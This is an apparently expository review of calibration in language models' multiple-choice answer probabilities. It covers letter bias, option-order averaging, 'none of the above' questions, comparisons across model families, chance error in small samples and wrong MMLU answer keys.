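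Letter bias should distort mainly the middle of the reliability curve, because it affects close decisions more than confident ones. In an invented example, the prior is 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 for A to D. If the model's belief is 0.40 for the options at A and D and 0.10 for the other two, the observed probabilities are about 0.60 for A and 0.23 for D, so the model appears to prefer A even though it believes the two are equally likely. If the belief is 0.97 for the option at D and 0.01 for each of the others, the observed probability of D is still 0.94. Tests on Llama 2 70B are consistent with this, since the answers that PriDe changed had an average probability of 0.35 before the correction, compared with 0.61 for all answers.

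This table gives the results on zero-shot MMLU, with the spread between letters in percentage points:

| Base model | Uncorrected: spread, accuracy | PriDe: spread, accuracy | Average of four orders: spread, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 30B | 8.5, 53.1% | 3.6, 54.0% | 3.2, 57.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0, 35.8% | 5.5, 40.2% | 6.1, 46.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1, 64.0% | 5.7, 64.3% | 2.5, 66.6% |
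| Falcon 40B | 6.7, 51.8% | 2.6, 52.3% | 5.0, 55.4% |

PriDe works best where the bias is large. In Llama 2 70B, which already had little bias, the spread grew slightly, perhaps because one average prior does not suit every question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that calibration may affect how closely the estimated prior matches a model's actual choices, but leave this to later work.

### Another meaning of "calibration"

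Zhao and colleagues correct for label bias with a method they call "contextual calibration". They replace the test input with an empty one such as "N/A" and record the probability the model gives each possible answer. An unbiased model would rate "N/A" as 50% positive and 50% negative, but after two solved examples GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. They divide the probabilities for real inputs by those for the empty input. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

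The procedure is like zeroing a scale, and a footnote in the paper distinguishes it from the statistical calibration of confidence against accuracy. A model that assigns 95% probability to each answer it chooses but is right 70% of the time, whichever letter it chooses, may have no label bias to remove, yet it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) also uses "calibrating" to describe taking a majority vote over ten random orders of the options. Results for either kind of "calibration" do not show that a model's probabilities match its accuracy.

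### Averaging over option orders

The right-hand column of the PriDe table comes from a simpler correction. The researcher shows the model each question with its options in all four rotations, then averages the probability of each option's text over the four letters. This raised zero-shot MMLU accuracy in all nine base models, by 2.6 to 13.1 points. The gains were largest in weaker models, whose answers had depended more on the order of the options.

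Averaging can also lower confidence. The highest average probability equals the average of the four rotations' highest probabilities if the same option is most probable in every rotation, and is lower otherwise. For example, if a model gives its top option 0.8 in every rotation but the top option changes, every option averages less than 0.8.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the effect on calibration in two small Qwen3 models. They pooled 1,200 questions from MMLU, HellaSwag and the two ARC science benchmarks, rescaled the letter probabilities and used a top-choice ECE:

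| Model | Orders | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | One | 67.6% | 49.4% | 0.182 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Average of four | 57.9% | 54.7% | 0.032 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | One | 91.4% | 67.4% | 0.240 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Average of four | 79.7% | 71.3% | 0.084 |

Both models started out overconfident, so lower confidence and higher accuracy each improved calibration. Averaging did not remove all dependence on option order. When Khan and colleagues reversed the options and averaged over four new rotations, the smaller model still changed its answer on 19% of the questions.

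These appear to be post-trained models, and the improvement may not carry over to base models. If a base model is already calibrated with the answer options in a single order, lowering its confidence while raising its accuracy makes it underconfident. Changes as large as those in the table would leave it underconfident by about 15 points. Averaged probabilities therefore need a new reliability curve, and possibly a new temperature, before anyone treats them as forecasts.

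Averaging over rotations of the options matters more when the list is long. In *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), it raised the accuracy of Granite 3.3 8B from 65.7% to 81.0% on a task with 20 options. Adding a correction for label preferences changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, as expected if the rotations had already cancelled most of the preference.

### "None of the above"

Letter probabilities measure how the options compare with one another, but not whether any of them is good. Suppose a model separately rated four options as 90%, 10%, 10% and 10% likely to be true. After rescaling to sum to 1, the first would have 0.75. Ratings of 9%, 1%, 1% and 1% would also give it 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues say of their own results that a model needs only the relative weights of the options to be calibrated on ordinary questions.

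"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether its models could handle a harder format by replacing the last option of each question, option D on MMLU, with "none of the above". If the original D was wrong, the right answer didn't change. If it was right, "none of the above" became the right answer, and the model had to reject all three remaining options to choose it.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply. Calibration on option D, which they plotted separately, also became much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. An ordinary letter bias cannot explain the difference, because only the option's wording changed, not its letter or position. A model that avoids "none of the above" is underconfident on D and, when D is right, puts too much probability on wrong answers.

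Giving the models five solved examples did not fix this, and neither did giving them 20. If "none of the above" is the right answer to a quarter of the questions, about one in four random sets of five examples will never show it as the answer, compared with fewer than one in 300 sets of 20. So with 20 examples, the models had almost certainly seen that the option could be right.

Part of the fall may come from the questions themselves. Kadavath and colleagues consider the replacement sensible for the vast majority of MMLU, but acknowledge that it makes some questions ambiguous or impossible. For instance, if a question asks for the best explanation and that option is removed, one of the remaining options is still the best. The training text may also contribute. If "none of the above" is usually wrong in the exams a model has read, a low probability for it would be calibrated for those exams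 but too low for this test.

Other models also tend not to choose "none of the above" when it is correct. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 3.2% on a version of MuSiQue (a set of multi-step questions) that tested this, and chose well-known names instead on 67.5% of the questions. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that targeted training raised accuracy on such questions to 57.7%, still well below accuracy on ordinary ones.

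Models choose "none of the above" much less often when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three decision models, which specialise in choosing from a list, after removing every correct option. When the remaining options were unrelated to the question, the models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. With the original wrong options from a set of European human rights cases, they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time. When "none of the above" was not offered for those cases, the models' average confidence was 0.83 to 0.87, although every available answer was wrong. These are not base models, but the results show that a wrong answer can receive a high probability when that probability is only relative to the other options.

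### True or false

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models on one answer at a time. They turned each benchmark question into two problems, one with the right answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong option. Each prompt gave the question and the proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The prompt left out the other options, so the model could not find the answer by comparing them.

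On the BIG-bench tasks, the 52-billion-parameter model's curve was close to the diagonal except near the two ends, where the model was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar, and more capable models were both more accurate and better calibrated. The errors at the two ends are probably the same error counted twice. The study's other curves include the probability of every option. If this curve also includes both "True" and "False", each answer given a probability of 0.95 is paired with an opposite answer given 0.05. If the answers given 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, those given 0.05 must be right 10% of the time.

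This is better evidence that a base model can judge a single option than any curve from ordinary multiple-choice questions. It also narrows down the failure with "none of the above", because the largest model could often tell that one proposed answer was wrong but did not reliably use three such judgements to choose the last option.

The calibration still depends on the mix of answers, because exactly half of the proposed answers were true. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to 100 proposed answers from four-option questions, of which 70 are true and 30 are wrong. The test used only one of the three wrong options from each question. If it had used all three, about 90 wrong options would have received that probability, and only 70 of the 160 answers, or 44%, would have been true. The same model would then be overconfident by 26 points.

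The true/false format also allows for bias. "True" was always the first option and labelled A, so a preference for the word, the letter or the position would be indistinguishable, and pooling "True" with "False" could hide any such preference.

The model was worse at judging its own answers than at judging options written by people. Without solved examples, it gave poorly calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 50%, that its own answers were true. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie near the boundary between what it would accept and what it would reject. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

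## Comparison of model families

Anthropic's curves and the GPT-4 plot each cover a single developer's models, and outside researchers cannot repeat either test. With open models, researchers can check whether good calibration is common among base models or depends on the family. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3.

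Every model was tested on MMLU in three ways. The base model and its post-trained version both received the question as plain text. The post-trained version also received it in its chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the assistant's reply. In the template, the assistant's reply already began with "Answer:", so the next token was still expected to be a letter. No prompt contained a solved example.

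| Model | Base: accuracy, ECE | Post-trained, plain text: accuracy, ECE | Post-trained, chat template: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 0.066 | 68.8%, 0.118 | 69.1%, 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 0.057 | 78.6%, 0.080 | 79.3%, 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 0.043 | 69.8%, 0.240 | 73.0%, 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 0.040 | 82.1%, 0.113 | 83.2%, 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 0.062 | 57.0%, 0.384 | 58.1%, 0.421 |
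| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 0.103 | 74.4%, 0.223 | 74.5%, 0.245 |

All six base models had a lower ECE than their post-trained versions. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027 to the ECE. ECE differed much less among the base models. Qwen3 had the lowest calibration errors, and Gemma 3 was the only family in which the larger base model was worse calibrated than the smaller one, although its accuracy was 23 percentage points higher.

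### Sample size and counting method

The six base models' accuracies all match multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the sample had only 285 questions. An accuracy given to two decimal places has about a 1 in 35 chance of matching by accident, so the chance of all six matching is less than one in a billion. Nine of the 12 post-trained results also match, and the three exceptions are all for Gemma 3.

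MMLU's development split has 285 questions, the five per subject that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside as solved examples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may have tested the models on this split or on another sample of five questions per subject. Either way, the standard error of each base model's accuracy is between 2.3 and 3.0 points, so the one-point difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B is too small to show which is more accurate.

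The effect on the ECE depends on the counting method. The paper describes an all-options count, but the reported ECEs and the Brier score of Gemma 3 4B's chat version fit a top-choice count better. Under an all-options count, even a model that put 100% on every answer it chose would have an ECE of only half its error rate. Ten of the 12 post-trained results are above this level. For example, Qwen3 4B with the chat template has a reported ECE of 0.242, while half its error rate is 0.135. The base results also fit a top-choice count better. The base Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.1971. Under an all-options count, this would be worse than the 0.1875 for giving every option 25%, which is hard to believe of a model that answers half the questions correctly and has an ECE of 0.062.

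If ECE is computed on only each model's top choice over 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 by chance, depending on its accuracy. Five of the six base models are close to that range. Their results are compatible with very good calibration but can't establish it, and they don't justify ranking Qwen3 above Llama 3.1.

Gemma 3 27B is the exception, because its calibration error of 0.103 is well above what chance would produce. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report whether the base models' errors are overconfidence or underconfidence. If they didn't rescale the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to 1, an average sum of 0.86 would be enough to produce Gemma's whole error, as underconfidence. The larger model might then be worse only at predicting that a letter comes next.

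*Mind the Gap*, which used a much larger sample, reports a different order. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest ECE, followed by Gemma 3 4B and then Qwen 2.5 7B. But Gemma's ECE was higher than Qwen's when the answer token omitted the space before the letter, so the choice of token can affect ECE more than the choice of family does.

### A different ranking with true/false judgements

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the models each of the four options separately as a proposed answer and recorded the probability each model assigned to it being true. This resembles Anthropic's true/false test, but only a quarter of the proposed answers were correct instead of half. They also corrected the raw probabilities for each model's general preference among the possible replies.

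| Base model | ECE, true/false | Brier score, true/false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 |

Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE of the six models, but its Brier score is almost the same as the score from assigning 25% to every option. It seems to be well calibrated because it hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B has nearly the same ECE and a Brier score about half of Gemma's, so its probabilities are informative about which answers are correct.

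The Qwen3 models had the lowest calibration errors with answer letters but have large errors here. So a family's calibration with answer letters is a poor predictor of its calibration on a slightly different task. When the researchers asked the base models to write their confidence as a percentage, the ECE was even higher, between 0.17 and 0.52.

### Base models scoring another model's answers

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used base models to correct the confidence of their post-trained versions. The post-trained model answers the question, and the base model then computes the probability of that answer from the same prompt. The MMLU test used 14,042 questions, five solved examples in each prompt and ten bins of equal width.

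| Family | ECE, post-trained model's own probability | ECE, base model's probability for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.038 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.257 | 0.039 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.247 | 0.047 |

With a sample this large, chance explains little of these errors. They are similar across the three base models but vary widely across the post-trained models. But the answer scored in the right-hand column may not be the base model's first choice, so that column isn't the usual top-choice ECE.

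Suppose a base model gives B a probability of 0.55 and C a probability of 0.35, and the post-trained model answers C. The recorded confidence is 0.35. If post-training has made the model better at such questions, C will be right more than 35% of the time and the base model will look underconfident. If the switch to C reflects no new knowledge, C should be right about 35% of the time and a calibrated base model will still look calibrated.

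This may partly explain why the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.038 here and only 0.004 in the five-shot test in *Mind the Gap*, which scored the model's own first choice. Another possible reason is that Tan and colleagues take the probability of the answer without rescaling it over the four letters. Both would cause underconfidence, but their paper doesn't give the direction of the MMLU errors. Its reliability curves are for TriviaQA, which has free-form answers. On that benchmark, the post-trained models were clearly overconfident and the base models were much closer to the diagonal.

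### Pythia and other early open families

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia, a family of eight base models built for research. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order, so, unlike in most model comparisons, differences between them come from size alone.

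On five-shot MMLU, all eight models scored only slightly better than guessing. But as model size increased, ECE fell steadily and confidence moved into a lower, narrower range. Since accuracy hardly changed, the small models must have been overconfident. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of what they can't do.

A simpler explanation is that the larger models spread their probability more evenly over the four answer letters, which is enough to lower the ECE of a model that is guessing. The lower ECE would be evidence of more than this only if the models were confident on some questions and right on most of those, and the Pythia models seldom were. The result still shows that small base models can be badly overconfident on questions they can't answer, even with five examples in the prompt.

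The same pattern appeared during training. Zhu and colleagues tested pretraining checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on MMLU barely rose, while its calibration kept improving until the last checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, where the ECE increased. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause, but no later checkpoints exist to test this.

The comparison of sizes was repeated with Llama 1, Llama 2 and OPT, an earlier family from Meta. Calibration improved with every increase in size in Llama 2 and OPT, but Llama 1 had outliers. These results were published as plots, and the direction of the errors isn't stated. Each of these families has only a few sizes, so a steady trend is weaker evidence than it is for Pythia.

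### Accuracy, size and calibration

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) is the largest early comparison across developers. It tested 30 models from 12 organisations with the same five-shot prompts and measured calibration as well as accuracy. Most were base models, including GPT-3, OPT (175 billion parameters), BLOOM (176 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). The main exceptions were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and a model from Anthropic, both instruction-tuned.

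HELM found no general rule linking accuracy to calibration. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, and the relation also depended on how each question was turned into a prompt. A ranking of model families by calibration on one benchmark may therefore be reversed on another. These results cover the size of the calibration error but not its direction, so they don't show whether the more accurate models on HellaSwag were overconfident or underconfident.

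*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives a reason to be careful with trends in ECE. A model that always puts 100% on its answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the maximum possible overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises. The paper found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond the effect of this limit in settings where models were mostly overconfident, and no relation at all where its theory predicted good calibration. It measured free-form answers grouped by meaning, but the same limit applies to multiple-choice answers.

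Applied to the post-trained models in the first table, the limit changes the picture considerably. This table assumes a top-choice count and uses the results with the chat template:

| Post-trained model | Error rate | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 | 0.167 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.207 | 0.109 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.270 | 0.242 | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.168 | 0.137 | 82% |
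| Gemma 3 4B | 0.419 | 0.421 | 101% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.255 | 0.245 | 96% |

In each family, the larger model makes fewer mistakes and has a much lower ECE, but its ECE is nearly the same share of the maximum its accuracy allows as the smaller model's. This share differs more between families. Gemma 3 gives almost every answer a probability near 1, while Llama 3.1's ECE is about half its maximum. Gemma 3 4B's share of 101% should be impossible for an overconfident model, and its accuracy is one of the three that don't fit a sample of 285. The reported accuracy and ECE may therefore not come from exactly the same questions.

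The base models don't show this pattern. Their ECEs are between 12% and 38% of their error rates, and much of that is probably due to chance. The limit can't explain the trend for Pythia either, because its error rate stayed close to 75% at every size.

### What post-training changes

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 post-trained chat models from seven series on five multiple-choice benchmarks, without solved examples, and found them consistently overconfident. The more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is not statistically significant with 14 models.

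However, the more accurate chat models were better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy and reached 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, so a strong chat model's confidence can still be used to decide which answers to check first.

How much calibration a model loses in post-training depends on the data and method. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 1 7B separately on Alpaca, a set of instructions researchers generated with an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, with both sets reduced to the same size. Alpaca harmed calibration more, which they attribute to its repetitive content. With OpenAssistant, calibration on MMLU was better than the base model's after one pass through the data and worse after further passes. Training only a small set of added parameters with LoRA also limited the loss of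 calibration.

They then applied reinforcement learning to the Alpaca-trained model and saw no significant further loss of calibration. Tan and colleagues got somewhat different results for Olmo 2, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of post-training. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.163 after instruction tuning, 0.196 after training on preferences and 0.212 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In both studies, most of the error was present after the first stage. The later stages seem to add a smaller amount that varies with the method, although a test on trivia questions can't show how they affect calibration on answer letters.

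The chat template contributes to the calibration loss in post-trained models, by an amount that varies between models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models asked to judge an answer were more confident when it appeared in their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 percentage points in the true/false version on MMLU. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.113 to 0.022, slightly below the base model's 0.027. In Gemma 3 4B it lowered the ECE from 0.655 to 0.403, still far above the base model's 0.021.

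Post-training doesn't appear to destroy the information behind the base model's probabilities. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal state back to the base model's, using questions without their answers. Passing the result through the base model's output layer gave an MMLU ECE of 0.034 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.089 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.053 for Olmo 2 7B. These errors are much closer to those of the full base models than to those of the post-trained models. Training the map requires the base model, so the method works only where developers release both versions.

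### Are recent base models comparable with those of 2022?

A model described as "base" has had no post-training, but its pretraining text may still include material that resembles post-training data. For example, OpenAI added problems from two mathematics benchmarks to GPT-4's pretraining data. Other developers may include exam questions or examples of instructions in the last part of pretraining, where they could have a larger effect on the finished model. A base model from 2025 may therefore have been trained on many more questions with lettered answer choices than one from 2022.

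The accuracies are at least compatible with this. Pythia's largest model, with 12 billion parameters, stayed near chance with five examples in the prompt, while Qwen3 4B, a third of that size, answered 67.7% of its questions correctly without any examples. Zhu and colleagues attributed Pythia's poor results to its lack of training on instructions. But GPT-3 had no such training either and reached 43.9% with examples. Size and the amount and quality of ordinary text can therefore also make a large difference, so we can't tell from accuracy alone what a developer put in the training data.

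Training on exam questions could affect calibration in opposite ways. It would teach a model to continue "Answer:" with a letter, which removes the underconfidence that many older models show without examples. But it would also push the model to put more probability on the correct letter. When He and colleagues tested this on Llama 1 13B, training on the format preserved calibration, but training on the correct letters made the model overconfident. The amount of training probably matters too, since one pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration on MMLU and later passes harmed it.

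Liang and colleagues also warn that their 30 models may have differed in their exposure to the test questions, and that little is known about the extent. If one family has seen more of MMLU than another, that alone could make it look better calibrated. Results from a sample of the development split would be especially doubtful, because the standard five-shot prompts include those questions with their answers.

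*Mind the Gap* found that Llama 3.1 8B was not noticeably overconfident on MMLU, whatever its pretraining data contained. Its low calibration error shows that a recent base model can be well calibrated, but not that training on ordinary text was enough to achieve this. A direct test would compare checkpoints of the same model from before and after the last part of pretraining, as Zhu and colleagues did with Pythia.

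Such tests require token probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) stopped using them to determine the models' answers because many commercial interfaces, including the one for Anthropic's Claude 3, didn't provide them. It instead uses the letter that the model writes, which is enough to compute accuracy but provides no measure of confidence to compare with accuracy.

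## Differences between subjects, benchmarks and languages

A single calibration error for MMLU averages over 57 subjects, and a model may be much better calibrated in some than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for such differences when they introduced the benchmark in 2020. Researchers have since compared the calibration of Llama and other base models across groups of subjects, benchmarks and languages.

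### GPT-3 by subject

Solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps that Hendrycks and colleagues found between GPT-3's average confidence and its accuracy in each subject:

| GPT-3 prompt | Largest gap in any subject | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 24 points | 0.63 |
| Few-shot | 14 points | 0.81 |

The correlation shows whether GPT-3's confidence was higher in the subjects where its accuracy was higher. This is a weaker property than calibration, because a model whose confidence was 20 points too high in every subject would still have a correlation of 1.

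GPT-3's few-shot accuracy ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy. Nine of the ten subjects with the lowest accuracy were scientific or mathematical and involved calculation, and GPT-3 also did badly on professional law and moral scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues single out elementary mathematics for poor calibration. GPT-3 could recite the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. They suggest that it picked up facts more readily than procedures. Such a model might recognise a question's topic and become confident without being able to work out the answer, but they didn't test this explanation. They did find that many of GPT-3's most confident mistakes were correct answers to slightly different questions.

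Part of the largest gap is due to chance. In a subject with 100 questions and an accuracy of 44%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 5 percentage points. The worst of 57 subjects will usually be off by about 2.5 standard errors. Many subjects have more than 100 questions and therefore smaller standard errors, so a model perfectly calibrated in every subject would probably still show a largest gap of around 10 points. The few-shot gap of 14 points is not far above that, but the zero-shot gap of 24 points is too large for chance alone to explain.

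These results come from a model that is weak by today's standards. Newer base models such as Llama 3.1 8B have a top-choice ECE below 0.01 on MMLU as a whole under favourable conditions, but they may still be miscalibrated in individual subjects.

### How errors in different subjects cancel out

Calibration errors in different subjects can cancel out in a pooled curve, just as errors on different letters can. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model answers two questions on each of two topics, always with a confidence of 0.8. Its answers are right 65% of the time on the first topic and 95% on the second. The average is 80%, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but it is overconfident by 15 points on the first topic and underconfident by 15 points on the second.

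They define a stricter kind of calibration that rules this out. With $h$ as the stated confidence, $Y$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ as the group to which a question and its answer belong, the condition is

$$E[Y \mid h = p,\ \beta = s] = p$$

for every confidence $p$ and every group $s$. Ordinary calibration is the special case with a single group. Manggala and colleagues tested their methods on MMLU and BIG-bench, but with confidence that the models Mistral and Gemma stated in words, so their measurements say nothing about letter probabilities.

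The same cancellation limits how large the pooled ECE can be. Let $g_{s,m}$ be accuracy minus confidence in bin $m$ of subject $s$, $n_{s,m}$ the number of answers in that bin, $n_s$ the number in the subject and $N$ the total. If every subject uses the same bin boundaries, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_m \Bigl|\sum_s \frac{n_{s,m}}{N}\, g_{s,m}\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\mathrm{ECE}_s$$

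The pooled ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the subjects' ECEs. The two are equal only if, within each bin, no subject is overconfident while another is underconfident. A pooled ECE below the single-subject average is therefore almost inevitable, and the size of the difference is more useful to know than its direction.

### Llama 1 and PaLM 2 on mixtures of subjects

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) reports that Llama 1 65B, a base model, is well calibrated on MMLU as a whole, with a lower ECE than on most of the 57 subjects taken separately. In an example with five subjects, the pooled ECE was 0.02, while the ECE for virology, the worst of the five, was 250% higher, or about 0.07. The paper attributes the difference to overconfidence in some subjects offsetting underconfidence in others.

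They also built 2,000 test mixtures, each made by drawing a few subjects at random and giving them random weights. A mixture might be 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology. Besides the Llama model they tested a smaller version and PaLM2-Large, a Google model. All three appear to be base models, since the paper leaves instruction-tuned models to future work. The table gives the average top-choice ECE over the mixtures, before and after several corrections:

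| Correction | Llama 1 30B | Llama 1 65B | PaLM2-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.063 |
| A temperature chosen on 20 answered questions from the mixture | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.079 |
| A correction predicted from 20 unanswered questions from the mixture | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.053 |

A single temperature barely helped, because lowering confidence in every subject worsens calibration where the model is already underconfident. Choosing a separate temperature for each mixture did worse, because 20 answers are too few to estimate it reliably.

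Li and colleagues developed the method in the last row. They trained a second, smaller Llama to predict, from 20 questions without their answers, how often the main model would be right above each of ten confidence thresholds. The smaller model can't check any answers, so it has to rely on the kind of question. Its success suggests that some of the error in a subject is systematic and predictable from the topic.

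Li and colleagues may not have kept all their test questions out of the training data, which weakens that evidence. They excluded the 20 sample questions for each test mixture but don't say whether they excluded the mixture's other questions, on which they measured the error. If those questions appeared in training, the smaller model could have learned accidental features of them. A second test is cleaner because they held out ten entire domains of XNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. The method still reduced PaLM2-Large's ECE there, from 0.064 to 0.049.

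These differences matter in practice when someone uses confidence to decide which answers to accept. Suppose a user wants 90% of the accepted answers to be right, and reads the necessary confidence threshold off a curve for all of MMLU. That threshold reached the target in only 59% of the mixtures with Llama 1 65B, and in 64% with PaLM2-Large. The predicted corrections raised these figures to 89% and 85%, but lowered recall, the share of correct answers that pass the threshold, from 0.51 to 0.39 for Llama and from 0.88 to 0.80 for PaLM.

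### Too few questions per subject

The smallest subjects in MMLU have about 100 test questions, so ten bins of equal count hold about ten answers each. With so few answers per bin, chance alone can produce a large ECE. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a probability of 0.5. The number of right answers in a bin of ten then follows a binomial distribution, and it will often be 4 or 6 instead of 5, and sometimes 3 or 7. The observed share of right answers differs from 0.5 by 0.123 on average, so the model has an expected ECE of about 12 points despite being perfectly calibrated.

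With $n$ answers per bin, the average gap at a probability of 0.5 is roughly $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks slowly:

| Questions | Answers per bin | Average gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the smallest subjects | 10 | 0.12 |
| 247, the average subject | 25 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 14,079, the full test set | 1,408 | 0.01 |

Chance matters less when the model is more certain. At a probability of 0.9, the average gap in a bin of ten is 0.07. Real subjects mix confident and doubtful answers, so their chance error is below the values in the table. Squaring the gaps increases the chance error, and the RMS calibration error in the coin-tossing example would be 0.158. GPT-3's RMS error of 19.4% on elementary mathematics is hard to interpret without knowing the number of bins.

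The same doubt applies to the virology example. An ECE of 0.07 is about what a well-calibrated model might show in a subject of average size if many of its answers had a confidence near 50%. Chance would also produce the general pattern Li and colleagues observed, that most subjects have a higher ECE than the whole benchmark, because accidental gaps, like real ones, go in both directions and cancel when the subjects are combined. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make some of their MMLU curves jagged, and say that XNLI, which has larger samples, confirms the finding.

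Researchers can estimate the chance error by simulation. They mark each answer as right with the probability the model gave it, compute the ECE of these simulated results, and repeat this several thousand times. If the measured ECE falls within the simulated range, the data don't show that the model is miscalibrated in that subject. Comparing average confidence with accuracy, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, is coarser but less noisy than computing ECE with ten bins. Researchers can also combine related subjects. MMLU's four broad groups average about 3,500 questions each, which reduces the chance error to about 0.02.

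### Wrong answer keys

More questions would not remove errors in the benchmark itself. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, based on a manual review of 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects. The rate was 57% in virology and 26% in logical fallacies.

A wrong key turns a correct answer into a recorded mistake, which makes a confident model look overconfident. Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated against the truth, that a share $e$ of the keys are wrong, and that each wrong key points at random to one of the three incorrect options. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right will then match the key with a frequency of

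$$(1-e)\,p + e\,\frac{1-p}{3}$$

The first term covers correct answers with a correct key. The second covers wrong answers that happen to match a wrong key. The apparent overconfidence is therefore $e(4p-1)/3$, which is zero for a guess at 25% and grows steadily with confidence. The table gives the measured accuracy if every faulty question had a wrong key, which is the worst case:

| Stated and true probability | All of MMLU (6.49%) | Logical fallacies (26%) | Virology (57%) |
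|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

An answer with 95% confidence would appear overconfident by 6 points on the benchmark as a whole, but by 53 points in virology.

Real effects are probably smaller than the worst case, because questions can have faults other than a wrong key. If two options are correct and the key accepts only one, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 will look well calibrated as long as the key favours neither systematically. If no option is correct, there is no true answer to judge the model's confidence against. Li and colleagues reported an ECE of about 0.07 for virology, far below the worst case, so either many of the faults in that subject are not wrong keys or their model was seldom confident in its answers.

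OpenAI reported an all-options ECE of 0.007 for GPT-4's base model on part of MMLU. If the model had been calibrated against the truth and 6.49% of the answer keys had been wrong, its ECE should have been about 0.03, assuming that it gave near-certain probabilities for around 70% of its answers. Under the same assumptions, an ECE of 0.007 would be consistent with fewer than 2% of the keys being wrong. OpenAI's subset may have had fewer wrong keys than the rest of MMLU, or the model may have been slightly underconfident about the truth, which would offset the wrong keys. The model may also have learned some of the wrong answers, since the questions came from public websites that may already have contained the mistakes.

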